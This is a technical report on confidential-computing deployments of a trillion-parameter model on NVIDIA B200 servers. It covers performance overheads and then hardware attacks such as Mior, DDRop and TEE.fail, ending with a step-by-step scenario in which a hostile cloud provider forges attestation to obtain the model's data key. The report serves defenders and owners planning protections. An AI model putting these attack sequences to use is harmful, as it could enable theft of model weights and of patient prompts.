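In practice, serving software often records only parts of a step. Asad and Grunseid say that vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other), which leaves about 185 commands per step. In their test with a nine-billion-parameter model, the protection lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 ms and reduced throughput by a third. The added 2.3 ms is close to what 185 commands would add at 12 µs each. Larger batches reduce the percentage slowdown because they spread the same delay over more work.

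### When the GPU waits for the processor

Standard software can lose even more time when it collects finished tokens. Normally, the program requests a copy of the new tokens and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the data has to pass through the staging buffer, and the request blocks the program until the copy is complete. The GPU then sits idle because the program hasn't given it the next step.

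This caused the 34 to 39 per cent loss in Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test. They ran Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the standard version of SGLang, an open-source serving program. With 64 users, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent and output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second.

The remedy is to have a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program prepares the next step. With this change and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost a median of 1.2 per cent of its speed across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5 per cent in the worst case. The improvement is partly due to the larger model. Verma and Drean found that on one H200, an eight-billion-parameter model lost 8 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter model only 1 per cent.

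An owner who uses vLLM can first try a simpler fix, turning off asynchronous scheduling. This feature normally saves time by overlapping copies with other work, but the copies cannot overlap in confidential mode, so trying to overlap them only adds work. When Yin and Wang turned it off on a B300, output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. This recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed.

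Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate thread, using a patch of about 30 lines. With 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised output from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. By these figures, it recovered about half of the gap and brought the protected server to 92 per cent of the unprotected speed, although Yin and Wang write in their abstract that it recovers up to 92 per cent of the gap.

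### The cost of traffic between GPUs

Once the software is in order, most of the remaining slowdown comes from the links between GPUs. In tensor parallelism, every GPU calculates part of each layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before continuing. B200 GPUs encrypt all of this traffic.

Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18 per cent, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. They reported a 10 per cent loss for the operation that adds up results across GPUs, but the speeds they measured, 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 GB per second with it, give a loss of 16 per cent. Encryption also increased the time for a small write to another GPU from 3.7 µs to 14.5 µs.

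The NVLink slowdown has been described as a delay that grows with the number of bytes encrypted. Verma and Drean's results suggest that each exchange also adds a fixed delay, of 10 to 15 µs on the B300. They found almost the same delay on the H200, which does not encrypt NVLink, so encryption is unlikely to be the cause, and they suspect the GPU's closed firmware. Losing multicast slows Blackwell further, because the GPUs have to do additions that the NVLink switch could otherwise do.

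Protection slows the GPUs less when answers are longer, because they exchange the most data while processing the prompt. They process all the prompt's tokens together and have to wait for large transfers. When they generate the answer, each step involves only one token per user, so the transfers are small and cause little delay. With 1,024-token prompts on eight B200s, the loss of speed fell from 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers to 1.1 per cent for 2,048-token answers.

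Making answers longer just to reduce the percentage slowdown would be pointless, since they would take more time overall. The result is useful for planning because the slowdown depends on the work. A hospital that sends long notes and wants short summaries may lose 10 per cent or more of its speed, while a service that writes long reports may slow down very little.

The owner has more control over how to split the model across GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 had half the percentage loss on four GPUs that it had on eight, and still delivered 94 per cent of the eight-GPU throughput. The example model cannot run on four GPUs because its 1 TB of weights needs at least six B200s.

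If the example model is a mixture of experts, the owner can place whole experts on different GPUs and let each GPU handle attention for its own group of users. Asad and Grunseid tested this arrangement with a 397-billion-parameter model. The loss in speed fell from 11.1 per cent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 1.9 per cent with about 32,000. When they instead split MiniMax's attention across pairs of GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0 to 14.5 per cent over the same range. The tests used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it favours keeping attention on one GPU. Every GPU then needs its own copy of the attention weights, though.

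Protection slows traffic between servers much more. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. A model that fits on one server should therefore run on one server.

### Training

Protection slows training more than well-configured serving because the GPUs exchange so much data during training. Asad and Grunseid measured the extra 11 to 13 per cent with 16-bit numbers. When they trained a 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, each step took 24 per cent longer with protection on. On this system, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one with or without protection.

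Verma and Drean measured larger losses with different training software. On eight H200s or B300s, the protection reduced throughput by 18 to 21 per cent when fine-tuning all of a model's weights, and by 30 to 32 per cent when training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. LoRA needs less calculation per step but almost as many commands and exchanges, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. A bank or hospital that adapts a model with LoRA should expect the larger loss.

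Lee and colleagues had found a far larger slowdown in 2025. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when every exchange was encrypted. That figure is a poor guide to current hardware because the B200 has dedicated encryption circuits. The researchers' remedy of combining gradients into fewer, larger messages still applies. For GPT-2 XL, it reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three.

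### Loading the 1 TB model

Before serving begins, the weights must cross the encrypted link from the processor to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second per GPU for large transfers. At that rate, moving 1 TB would take 100 seconds through one GPU's link, or 12.5 seconds if all eight GPUs each loaded 125 GB at the same time.

Adding processor threads does not help. With 16 threads, the rate for one GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid conclude that the only way to go faster is to use more GPUs in parallel, but they tested only one CUDA context (one program's session with the GPU). Yin and Wang used several contexts on a B300 and reached 34 GB per second, which would load 125 GB in under four seconds.

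Asad and Grunseid's paper also gives a slower rate, 3.5 GB per second with protection compared with 51.6 GB per second without it. At these rates, each GPU in the example would need 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The owner should measure the rate on the actual server.

Inefficient software can make loading take far longer than the link requires. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with vLLM's default loader, or about 0.22 GB per second. At that rate, the example would take more than nine minutes, even with all eight GPUs loading at once. A loader that prepared several contexts in advance reduced their time to 8.4 seconds. They ran both loaders in confidential mode, so the comparison does not show how much of the original delay came from the protection.

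Storage may be even slower. To finish in 12.5 seconds, the VM would have to receive and decrypt 80 GB per second, but a 10-gigabit network link delivers only 1.25 GB per second.

Attestation adds little by comparison. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 seconds for a confidential VM with one H200. They ran the verifier on the same machine and stored Intel's certificates in advance, so checking eight GPUs over a network would take somewhat longer.

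### Settings and spare capacity

For the example server, the owner should choose serving software already adapted to confidential mode, record as much of each step as possible in CUDA graphs, and keep the weights on the GPUs. The owner should also retest several common ways to speed up a model, because they depend on low-overhead communication.

| Usual technique | What happened in confidential mode |
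|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together | The overhead on one Blackwell GPU rose from 21–26% to about 70%, according to Verma and Drean |
| Pinned memory, which fixes data in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly | Transfers fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary memory still managed 15.0, according to Verma and Drean |
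| Moving a conversation's stored intermediate results to the server's memory and back | The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 ms, according to Yin and Wang; turning off asynchronous scheduling cut it to 413 ms |

The server also needs spare capacity, because a protected system can become overloaded with fewer simultaneous requests. In Mozilla's tests, the 30-billion-parameter model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one. Wang and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 per cent of extra capacity as a starting point for a single H100. That is also a sensible allowance for the example until the owner has tested the real model with realistic traffic.

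### Tuning without the usual profiling tools

This testing is harder without GPU tracing or a reliable timing function. False timings can also slow the model down, because some software tries several versions of a GPU program and keeps the one that appears fastest. For FlashInfer, a library of such programs, NVIDIA lists a fix that reads a different GPU clock.

Engineers can also watch power use, since a GPU uses less power while it waits. In the Qwen3-8B test, power fell from 687 to 543 watts when Asad and Grunseid turned protection on. A similar drop on the owner's server would suggest that the software is leaving the GPU idle.

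Asad and Grunseid had to use the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. This mode adds delays, so they measured throughput in separate runs. They also had to restart the machine between tests, because earlier programs could leave a GPU running slowly while it reported full utilisation. One such run showed a 16 per cent loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2 per cent.

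## Attacks by a hostile host's software, and patching against them

Someone who controls the host's software can attack a model without entering the data centre. The confidential VM is the natural target because an attacker who can read its memory does not need to exploit a flaw in the B200.

This attacker may be a customer rather than the service provider. Researchers used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 GB of host memory from inside a customer's VM at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). They would have seen a confidential VM's memory as ciphertext. But a customer who can read host memory this way may also be able to take over the hypervisor, and most of the attacks below begin with control of the hypervisor.

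### Four attacks through AMD's internal network

Between April and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. All four exploit Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, the memory controllers, attached devices and the Secure Processor. The *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and the hypervisor configure this network. That was reasonable when customers trusted both, but SEV-SNP treats both as hostile while the Secure Processor still relies on the network to deliver its reads and writes to the right place.

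| Attack | Made public | What the host does | Processors | AMD's fix for server makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Makes the Secure Processor's writes to memory disappear | AMD lists fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | November to December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Diverts those writes into the chip's control registers | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | November to December 2025 |
| Staleus | June 2026 | Makes the Secure Processor work with out-of-date data | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | November to December 2025 |
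| Mior | November 2026 | Diverts the writes to a device the attacker controls | Tested on Zen 5 | Firmware in August 2026, with more planned for December |

*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that a host can trick AMD's Secure Processor into changing settings that the host itself may not touch. The host does this by rerouting the processor's routine memory accesses to control registers. It can then rewrite any setting on the chip, including the one that stops attached devices from reading a confidential VM's memory.

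*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploits the caches, where the cores keep recently used data. The processor normally makes sure that every component sees the latest value, but the paper identifies a setting that exempts the Secure Processor. When the Secure Processor writes data to main memory, a core's cache can later overwrite it with a different value. The attack uses this to forge the record of a VM's policy and switch on debugging.

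AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD rates its severity 4.0 out of 10 in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* and writes that the attack requires precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that it succeeded every time. AMD also assumes no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers used debugging to read the VM's memory. AMD makes the same assumption in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), where it rates Fabricked 5.9, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes full read and write access. An owner who acted only on scores of 7 or more would have ignored both attacks.

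### How Mior leaves memory unprotected

SEV-SNP depends on the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. Mior interferes while the Secure Processor is setting up this table. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. The attacker alters the BIOS so that the chip's memory-routing settings stay unlocked.
2. When SEV-SNP starts, the Secure Processor writes the table. The attacker routes these writes to the memory of a graphics card instead of main memory.
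3. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor then reads the values back to check them. The card returns the right values, and start-up finishes without an error.
4. Part of the real table in main memory is still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.
5. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table's protections.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable PCIe device. A service provider has all three. The summary in *Mior* (2026) classifies the attack as software-only because the attacker doesn't have to open the server or tap a wire.

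The researchers demonstrated two uses of the attack. In one, they turned on debugging for a confidential VM that forbade it, and had the Secure Processor read and write the VM's memory. In the other, they copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's attestation reports identified it as the harmless one. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. Ciphertext hiding, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a VM's memory, did not prevent the attack.

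In the example, either use would expose the model. The provider could read the data key from the VM's memory, or the session keys that protect traffic to the eight GPUs. It could also run its own program in the VM and use a forged measurement to have the key service send the data key there. The GPUs would still pass attestation, because nothing is wrong with them.

The team tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines. AMD lists firmware for the Secure Processor dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers the wider platform update in December, a month after the attack became public. Mior is separate from Fabricked, though both go through the network, and it works even with the Fabricked fix installed. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack, had already corrupted the same table by another route.

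Switching to Intel's processors may not avoid such attacks. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no comparable security processor, but Giersfeld and colleagues leave open whether Intel's internal network has flaws like the one behind BreakFAST. Intel does not document its checks on that network, so outsiders can hardly examine them. Intel also disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026 (Kovacs 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*).

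### Side channels and the 32-byte key

Side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing, are usually slow and noisy, so they are a poor way to copy 1 TB of weights. They are better suited to stealing the data key, which is only 32 bytes long and which the VM reuses for every piece of the file it decrypts.

Timing is the classic source of information leaks, and Giner, Neela and Gruss found a timing leak in the way SEV-SNP handles its caches. The host is allowed to read a VM's memory in encrypted form, so the cache could hold both an encrypted and a decrypted copy of the same data. AMD keeps the two consistent by removing one copy when something accesses the other. The host can therefore time its own accesses to tell which parts of memory the VM has just used. If the VM's program looks up different addresses for different keys, this pattern reveals something about the key.

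Power readings can also leak secrets. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, which makes the processor repeat parts of the VM's code until a faint signal in the readings becomes clear enough to reveal bytes of an AES key. AMD says the attack is another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and needs the processor's power-reporting interface. An SEV-SNP customer can set a policy that requires the host to switch this interface off.

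Skyfall, disclosed in the same week as Mior, recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache. To find cached data quickly, an AMD processor compares short hashes of addresses. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose an address of their own whose hash matches that of a protected address, and the processor may briefly use the wrong data. The hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, which leaves part of the VM's saved state in the cache, and then samples that state. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had altered the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to run the VM step by step until the key appeared in the registers, which the researchers consider possible with an existing tool.

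Patterns in ciphertext can also reveal secrets. SEV-SNP always encrypts a given value at a given address to the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when an earlier value returns. A program that stores 0 or 1 at one address according to each bit of a key would reveal the key. *Heracles* (2025) strengthened this attack. The hypervisor can request that a VM's pages be moved, and the hardware re-encrypts them for the new address in a predictable way. The host can use these moves to test guesses about a secret by comparing its ciphertext with that of known data at the same address.

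### HyperTheft, an attack aimed at weights

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used ciphertext patterns to target a model instead of a key. Their attack, HyperTheft, worked against neural networks running on the main processor inside a TEE. The host recorded how the encrypted memory changed while the network processed a single input. A second neural network, trained beforehand on such recordings, then generated weights for a model that behaved similarly to the victim's, although the weights did not match exactly.

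The attack needed a host that could read the ciphertext and a model that ran on the processor. The attacker also had to train the second network beforehand, and the models it targeted were tiny compared with a modern language model. In the example, the calculation happens on the GPUs, where the firewall stops the host from reading the weights even as ciphertext. The encrypted transfers to the GPUs also do not reveal when data repeats.

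Processors have improved too. TDX returns zeros when the host reads private memory, and AMD's newest processors offer ciphertext hiding. The owner should require ciphertext hiding in the VM's policy, because a host can otherwise leave it off. HyperTheft is still a warning for anyone who runs a small model entirely on an older AMD processor. Ciphertext hiding also doesn't stop an interposer from reading the encrypted data on the memory bus.

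### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks change data instead of reading it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. If a program activates one row often enough, charge can leak from a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits, even if the program has no permission to access the neighbouring row.

GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that University of Toronto researchers disclosed in August 2026, flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of four NVIDIA workstation cards. With error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The same team's 2025 attack flipped 16 bits per gigabyte on one of these card models.

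NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the remedy. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but three can cause it to repair the block incorrectly. During a day of hammering on an RTX A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. Each of the 11 stopped every program on the card until a reset. They also used bit flips to gain full control of the host.

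These results don't show whether a B200 is vulnerable. Its HBM is built differently from GDDR6, and the researchers had to work out the timing of the GDDR6 chips' built-in defence before they could evade it. An attacker would have to repeat that work for HBM, and might fail. But HBM can't be assumed immune, since the defence that failed on these cards had also looked sufficient a year earlier.

The way the example server is used is more reassuring, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, and only the owner's VM can run programs on the server's eight GPUs. A service that lets customers upload their own GPU code would lose this advantage, so it should give each customer a separate GPU and watch the error counters, as the researchers advise.

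### The thin record on the GPU's confidential mode

Far less is public about flaws in the GPU's own confidential mode. The best-documented weaknesses are the readable command headers and timing signals that Gu and colleagues found, and those exposed no weights. NVIDIA's security bulletins usually describe each flaw in a sentence or two and seldom explain how it would affect confidential mode.

In a typical bulletin from February 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that an administrator of a server's baseboard management controller could also gain administrator access to the management controller on eight-GPU Hopper boards. The hardware around the GPUs therefore has flaws that a service provider could use, although this one was not shown to break confidential mode, which is designed not to trust such controllers.

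Such a short record is weak evidence of safety, because NVIDIA's hardware is harder to study. Researchers found AMD's flaws by analysing processors that they could buy and reconfigure, while NVIDIA's firmware is closed and an eight-GPU server is expensive. Ordinary driver bulletins also matter to the owner, because the GPU driver runs inside the confidential VM and reads data from shared memory that the host can alter. A bug in the driver could therefore give the host access to the VM.

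### Updating a server and cutting off the old version

Installing a fix is not enough, because a hostile host can put the old firmware back. The owner has to make the key service refuse it:

1. The service provider installs the new BIOS, microcode and firmware. The owner rebuilds the VM image with the current kernel and GPU driver.
2. The owner has one updated server attest, and checks that its reports show the new versions.
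3. The owner raises the minimum versions in the key-release policy and removes the old reference values. The verifier also downloads the vendors' latest lists of revoked certificates.
4. The owner encrypts the model under a new data key and destroys the old key encryption key.
5. The provider stops each VM and starts it again. The VM attests and receives the new key.

The restart matters because the policy applies only when a VM requests a key. A VM that received its key last month still has the weights, even if it would fail the current policy. Some fixes also take effect only after a restart. Google Cloud told customers to update the operating system and then stop and start their VMs to address three side-channel flaws in AMD's Zen 5 processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

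Replacing the data key is worthwhile only if the old one may have leaked, as it could have on a server vulnerable to Mior.

AMD processors report a separate version number for each firmware component, so "the minimum version" is really several numbers. AMD (2026) published the values that exclude BreakFAST in its May bulletin, and they differ from those for Fabricked:

| Processor | Required after Fabricked | Required after BreakFAST |
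|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | SNP at least 0x1D, mitigation bit 4 | The same |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | SNP at least 0x1C | Bootloader at least 0xC |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | SNP at least 0x5 | TEE at least 0x2 |

SNP is the firmware that manages confidential VMs, and TEE here is the Secure Processor's operating system. The host can load new SNP firmware without replacing the BIOS, so one component can be current while another is out of date. If an owner had raised only the minimum SNP version in April, their policy would not have rejected machines vulnerable to BreakFAST in May. The policy should therefore set a minimum version for every component.

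### When outdated firmware is still accepted

AMD designed its attestation keys to make a minimum version enforceable. Each chip has a secret root seed, *r*. In simplified form, firmware with version number *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a seed made by applying a hash function *H* repeatedly:

*s*(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to *r*

Firmware version 3 receives a seed hashed 252 times, and version 5 receives a seed hashed 250 times. Version 5 can compute version 3's seed by hashing its own twice more. Computing version 5's seed from version 3's would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore sign reports as version 3 or older, but not as version 5.

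This protects only an owner who rejects version 3. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used old firmware to run their own code on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 generation. The firmware's signature covers its encrypted form, not the decrypted program, so by changing the decryption key they made genuine, signed firmware decrypt into something that started their code. AMD fixed this in 2021, but Milan will still load the old version. If the key policy accepts that version, the attacker can sign a report with any contents, and the key service will send the data key in response.

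Shen and Qin then bypassed the minimum version as well. The root seed is stored in 256 fuses. Firmware cannot read them after start-up, but Shen and Qin found that it can still burn them, turning a 0 into a 1. They burn one fuse, restart the machine and check whether its attestation key has changed. The key changes only if the bit was 0. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole seed, which lets the attacker sign reports for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

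The owner cannot stop this attack on Milan by requiring any version number in a policy, so the best defence is to refuse that generation altogether. This matters even though the example server probably uses a newer processor, because a verifier that accepts any AMD chip would also accept a forged report from a Milan machine in the attacker's office. The newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Shen and Qin did not test whether the fuses in those processors can be burned in the same way.

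### How long an update takes

Cloud providers rarely publish how quickly they update their fleets, but the dates of the fixes set a lower limit on how long an update takes. The BreakFAST researchers told AMD about the flaw on 26 September 2025. Server makers received the fix for Zen 5 after 61 days and for Zen 4 after 80. They then had to build and test a BIOS for each server model, and providers had to move customers off each machine to restart it. The attack became public on 12 May 2026, so providers had up to five and a half months to finish. Embedded versions of the Zen 5 processors got their fix only in April, a month before publication.

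*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) showed that a host can shift the stack pointer, which a program in a VM uses to keep track of its place in memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack could recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD released microcode patches in July and October 2025, before the attack became widely known in January 2026.

On Zen 5, the firmware release of 26 November 2025 contained the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. A provider that installed it promptly was protected from all three attacks before they became public, while one that waited for news of an attack started patching in April 2026 at the earliest. The owner should therefore write a deadline for routine firmware updates into the contract, and check the versions in the attestation reports to see whether the provider meets it.

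The choice is harder with Mior because the attack became public before server makers were due to receive the full platform update. Until the provider has installed that update and the reports show it, an owner who does not trust the provider can move the model to an Intel server, keep it off rented machines, or accept the risk. If the weights are worth stealing this way, moving to an updated Intel server is the most practical option, provided Intel has fixed the November flaws in TDX.

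## Physical attacks on server memory

A confidential VM's memory consists of modules plugged into the server's motherboard. An attacker can tap the wires between the processor and this memory by inserting an interposer between a module and its slot, and no firmware update can prevent this. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the modules, but the encryption has two weaknesses that an attacker with an interposer can exploit.

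The cost of equipment used to be a serious obstacle to these attacks. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out what a protected program was doing from the memory addresses it used. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for such a set-up. Their own set-up cost less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could build it from second-hand parts.

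### Deterministic encryption and missing freshness

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in small blocks. In simplified form, the ciphertext *C* of a block depends on the VM's key *K*, the block's address *A* and the value stored there, *P*:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *P*)

Storing the same value at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, a property called deterministic encryption. An attacker who records the memory traffic can look for the same ciphertext patterns that a hostile host could look for. If the attacker can also predict some of the values a program will store, they can match those values to the recorded ciphertexts and recognise them later.

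Nothing in the encryption formula changes over time, so old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its original address, and the processor can't tell it from the latest value. This means the encryption doesn't guarantee freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no page numbers or dates.

The encrypted link to the GPU has neither weakness, because its encryption uses message counters. Messages arrive in order, so one counter is enough for a whole channel. Memory encryption would need a separate counter for every block, because a program can read its memory in any order. Intel's SGX processors for PCs had stronger memory encryption that also protected against replay, but it covered only 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections on servers to cover as much as 1 TB.

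### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers published four interposer attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Steals an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Reads and changes SGX memory; falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
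| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Steals an Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP VM |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Exposes a TDX VM's memory; forges a TDX measurement |

WireTap exploits deterministic encryption to extract keys from memory traffic, as Underhill (2025) describes in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that this takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them the secret from which it derives its keys.

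Battering RAM exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so the attacker can save encrypted data and put it back later. BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, also used overlapping addresses, but Intel and AMD fixed it in software. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that Battering RAM creates the overlap after start-up, when the processor has stopped checking for it. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, says the flaw is in the hardware design and has no easy fix.

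Neither attack works on DDR5, which the processors in B200 servers normally use.

### How TEE.fail steals an attestation key

Every Intel server with TDX runs a small Intel program in an SGX enclave. This program holds a key for certifying the machine's attestation keys, and TEE.fail extracts that key while the program is using it.

To sign something, the program fills a table with precomputed values, then uses the bits of the secret key to choose which entries to read. The interposer records the ciphertext of each entry as the program stores it. When the same ciphertext crosses the wires again, the attacker knows which entry the program has read, and therefore a few bits of the key. The attacker can recover the whole key by observing the program produce a single signature. The attacker must also control the host's operating system to make the program's data pass through the one memory channel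 that the interposer can watch.

With this key, the attacker can sign a TDX or SGX report containing any measurements, on any computer. The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", so prompt patching would not have helped. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

Common defences against side channels fail too. Programmers often write cryptographic code so that its timing doesn't depend on the key, but Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from such code in a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor. Ciphertext hiding did not help, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

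The attack also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking anything in the GPU. The researchers took a genuine GPU report from one computer and presented it as their own on another, so a language-model application passed NVIDIA's check while running outside any TEE. Software in the confidential VM ties a GPU's report to a particular server, and a forged processor report lets the attacker replace that software.

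TEE.fail is quick enough to carry out during a maintenance visit, though accounts differ on how long it takes. The Ritual engineer's survey gives about 15 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of three minutes.

### How DDRop makes writes disappear

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, and its second-hand equipment needs the memory to run more slowly than normal, which the server's owner might notice. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed and blocks writes to memory. Its board makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and stops the error signal from reaching the processor, so the old value stays in place and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

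An attacker can fit the board in minutes during one visit and do everything else through software on the host. On TDX, the attack begins with page tables, which list where each VM's memory is. When the TDX module creates a page table, it first fills the table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker put there earlier. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this step works every time.

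The attacker can use this access against another customer's VM by switching on debug mode. The setting is a single bit in a block encrypted with a key the attacker doesn't have. Whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of switching debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, five give a 97 per cent chance that at least one works. The host then copies the VM's memory in plaintext and restores the original block. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

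The other method uses only the attacker's VM. The TDX module stores that VM's measurement encrypted with the VM's own key, so the attacker can overwrite it with a value of their choice, such as the measurement of the model owner's approved software. When the VM requests an attestation, the TDX module signs a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode detects data written under the wrong key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory and switched on debugging only in the default mode. The forged measurement works in both modes, because the attacker writes it under the right key.

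De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can make VMs protected by SEV-SNP work with old data, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. That difference isn't a strong reason to choose AMD, since Battering RAM forged SEV-SNP attestation on DDR4 and TEE.fail extracted keys from an AMD machine with DDR5.

### How the example model would be lost

Suppose the service provider wants the trillion-parameter model, and the owner's key service accepts any genuine Intel server that runs the approved software. The provider can use TEE.fail on a spare server and never touch the rented one:

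1. The provider steals the certifying key from the spare server.
2. It asks the owner's key service for the data key, as a newly started VM would, and receives a nonce.
3. It generates a one-time key pair on an ordinary computer. It then forges a processor report with the approved measurement, the nonce and the one-time public key.
4. It adds eight genuine reports from B200s elsewhere in the building.
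5. The key service finds nothing wrong, encrypts the data key with the one-time public key and sends it.
6. The provider recovers the data key and decrypts the 1 TB file, which is already in its storage system.

The GPUs work as designed throughout the attack, and the provider never has to read their HBM. The key service logs an ordinary key release, which the provider could explain by saying that the VM had crashed and restarted.

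With DDRop, the provider can get the same result by starting its own VM on a server with an interposer and giving it the approved measurement. Turning on cryptographic integrity would not prevent this. In the default mode, the provider could also wait until the owner's VM has the data key and read it through debug mode. The provider needs to steal only 32 bytes, so an interposer's slow, narrow view is enough. Flashbots, a research company that uses TEEs for the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar point about attestation keys, where leaking even a few secret bits can undermine the whole system.

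The hospital's notes are also at risk, because an attacker could use a forged report to trick the hospital into encrypting its prompts for a machine that stores them.

### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) repeats its 2021 statement that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attackers. It says it will not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

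Schneier replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. They add that someone could install an interposer while a server is in transit, or a government could compel access.

The chip companies disclosed in their technical papers that the protection excludes physical attacks. This exclusion removes much of what the model owner wanted, because a provider that owns the building can attempt a physical attack whenever a software attack fails. The protection still works against network intruders and against administrators who can't enter the server room. These people far outnumber those who can open a server unobserved.

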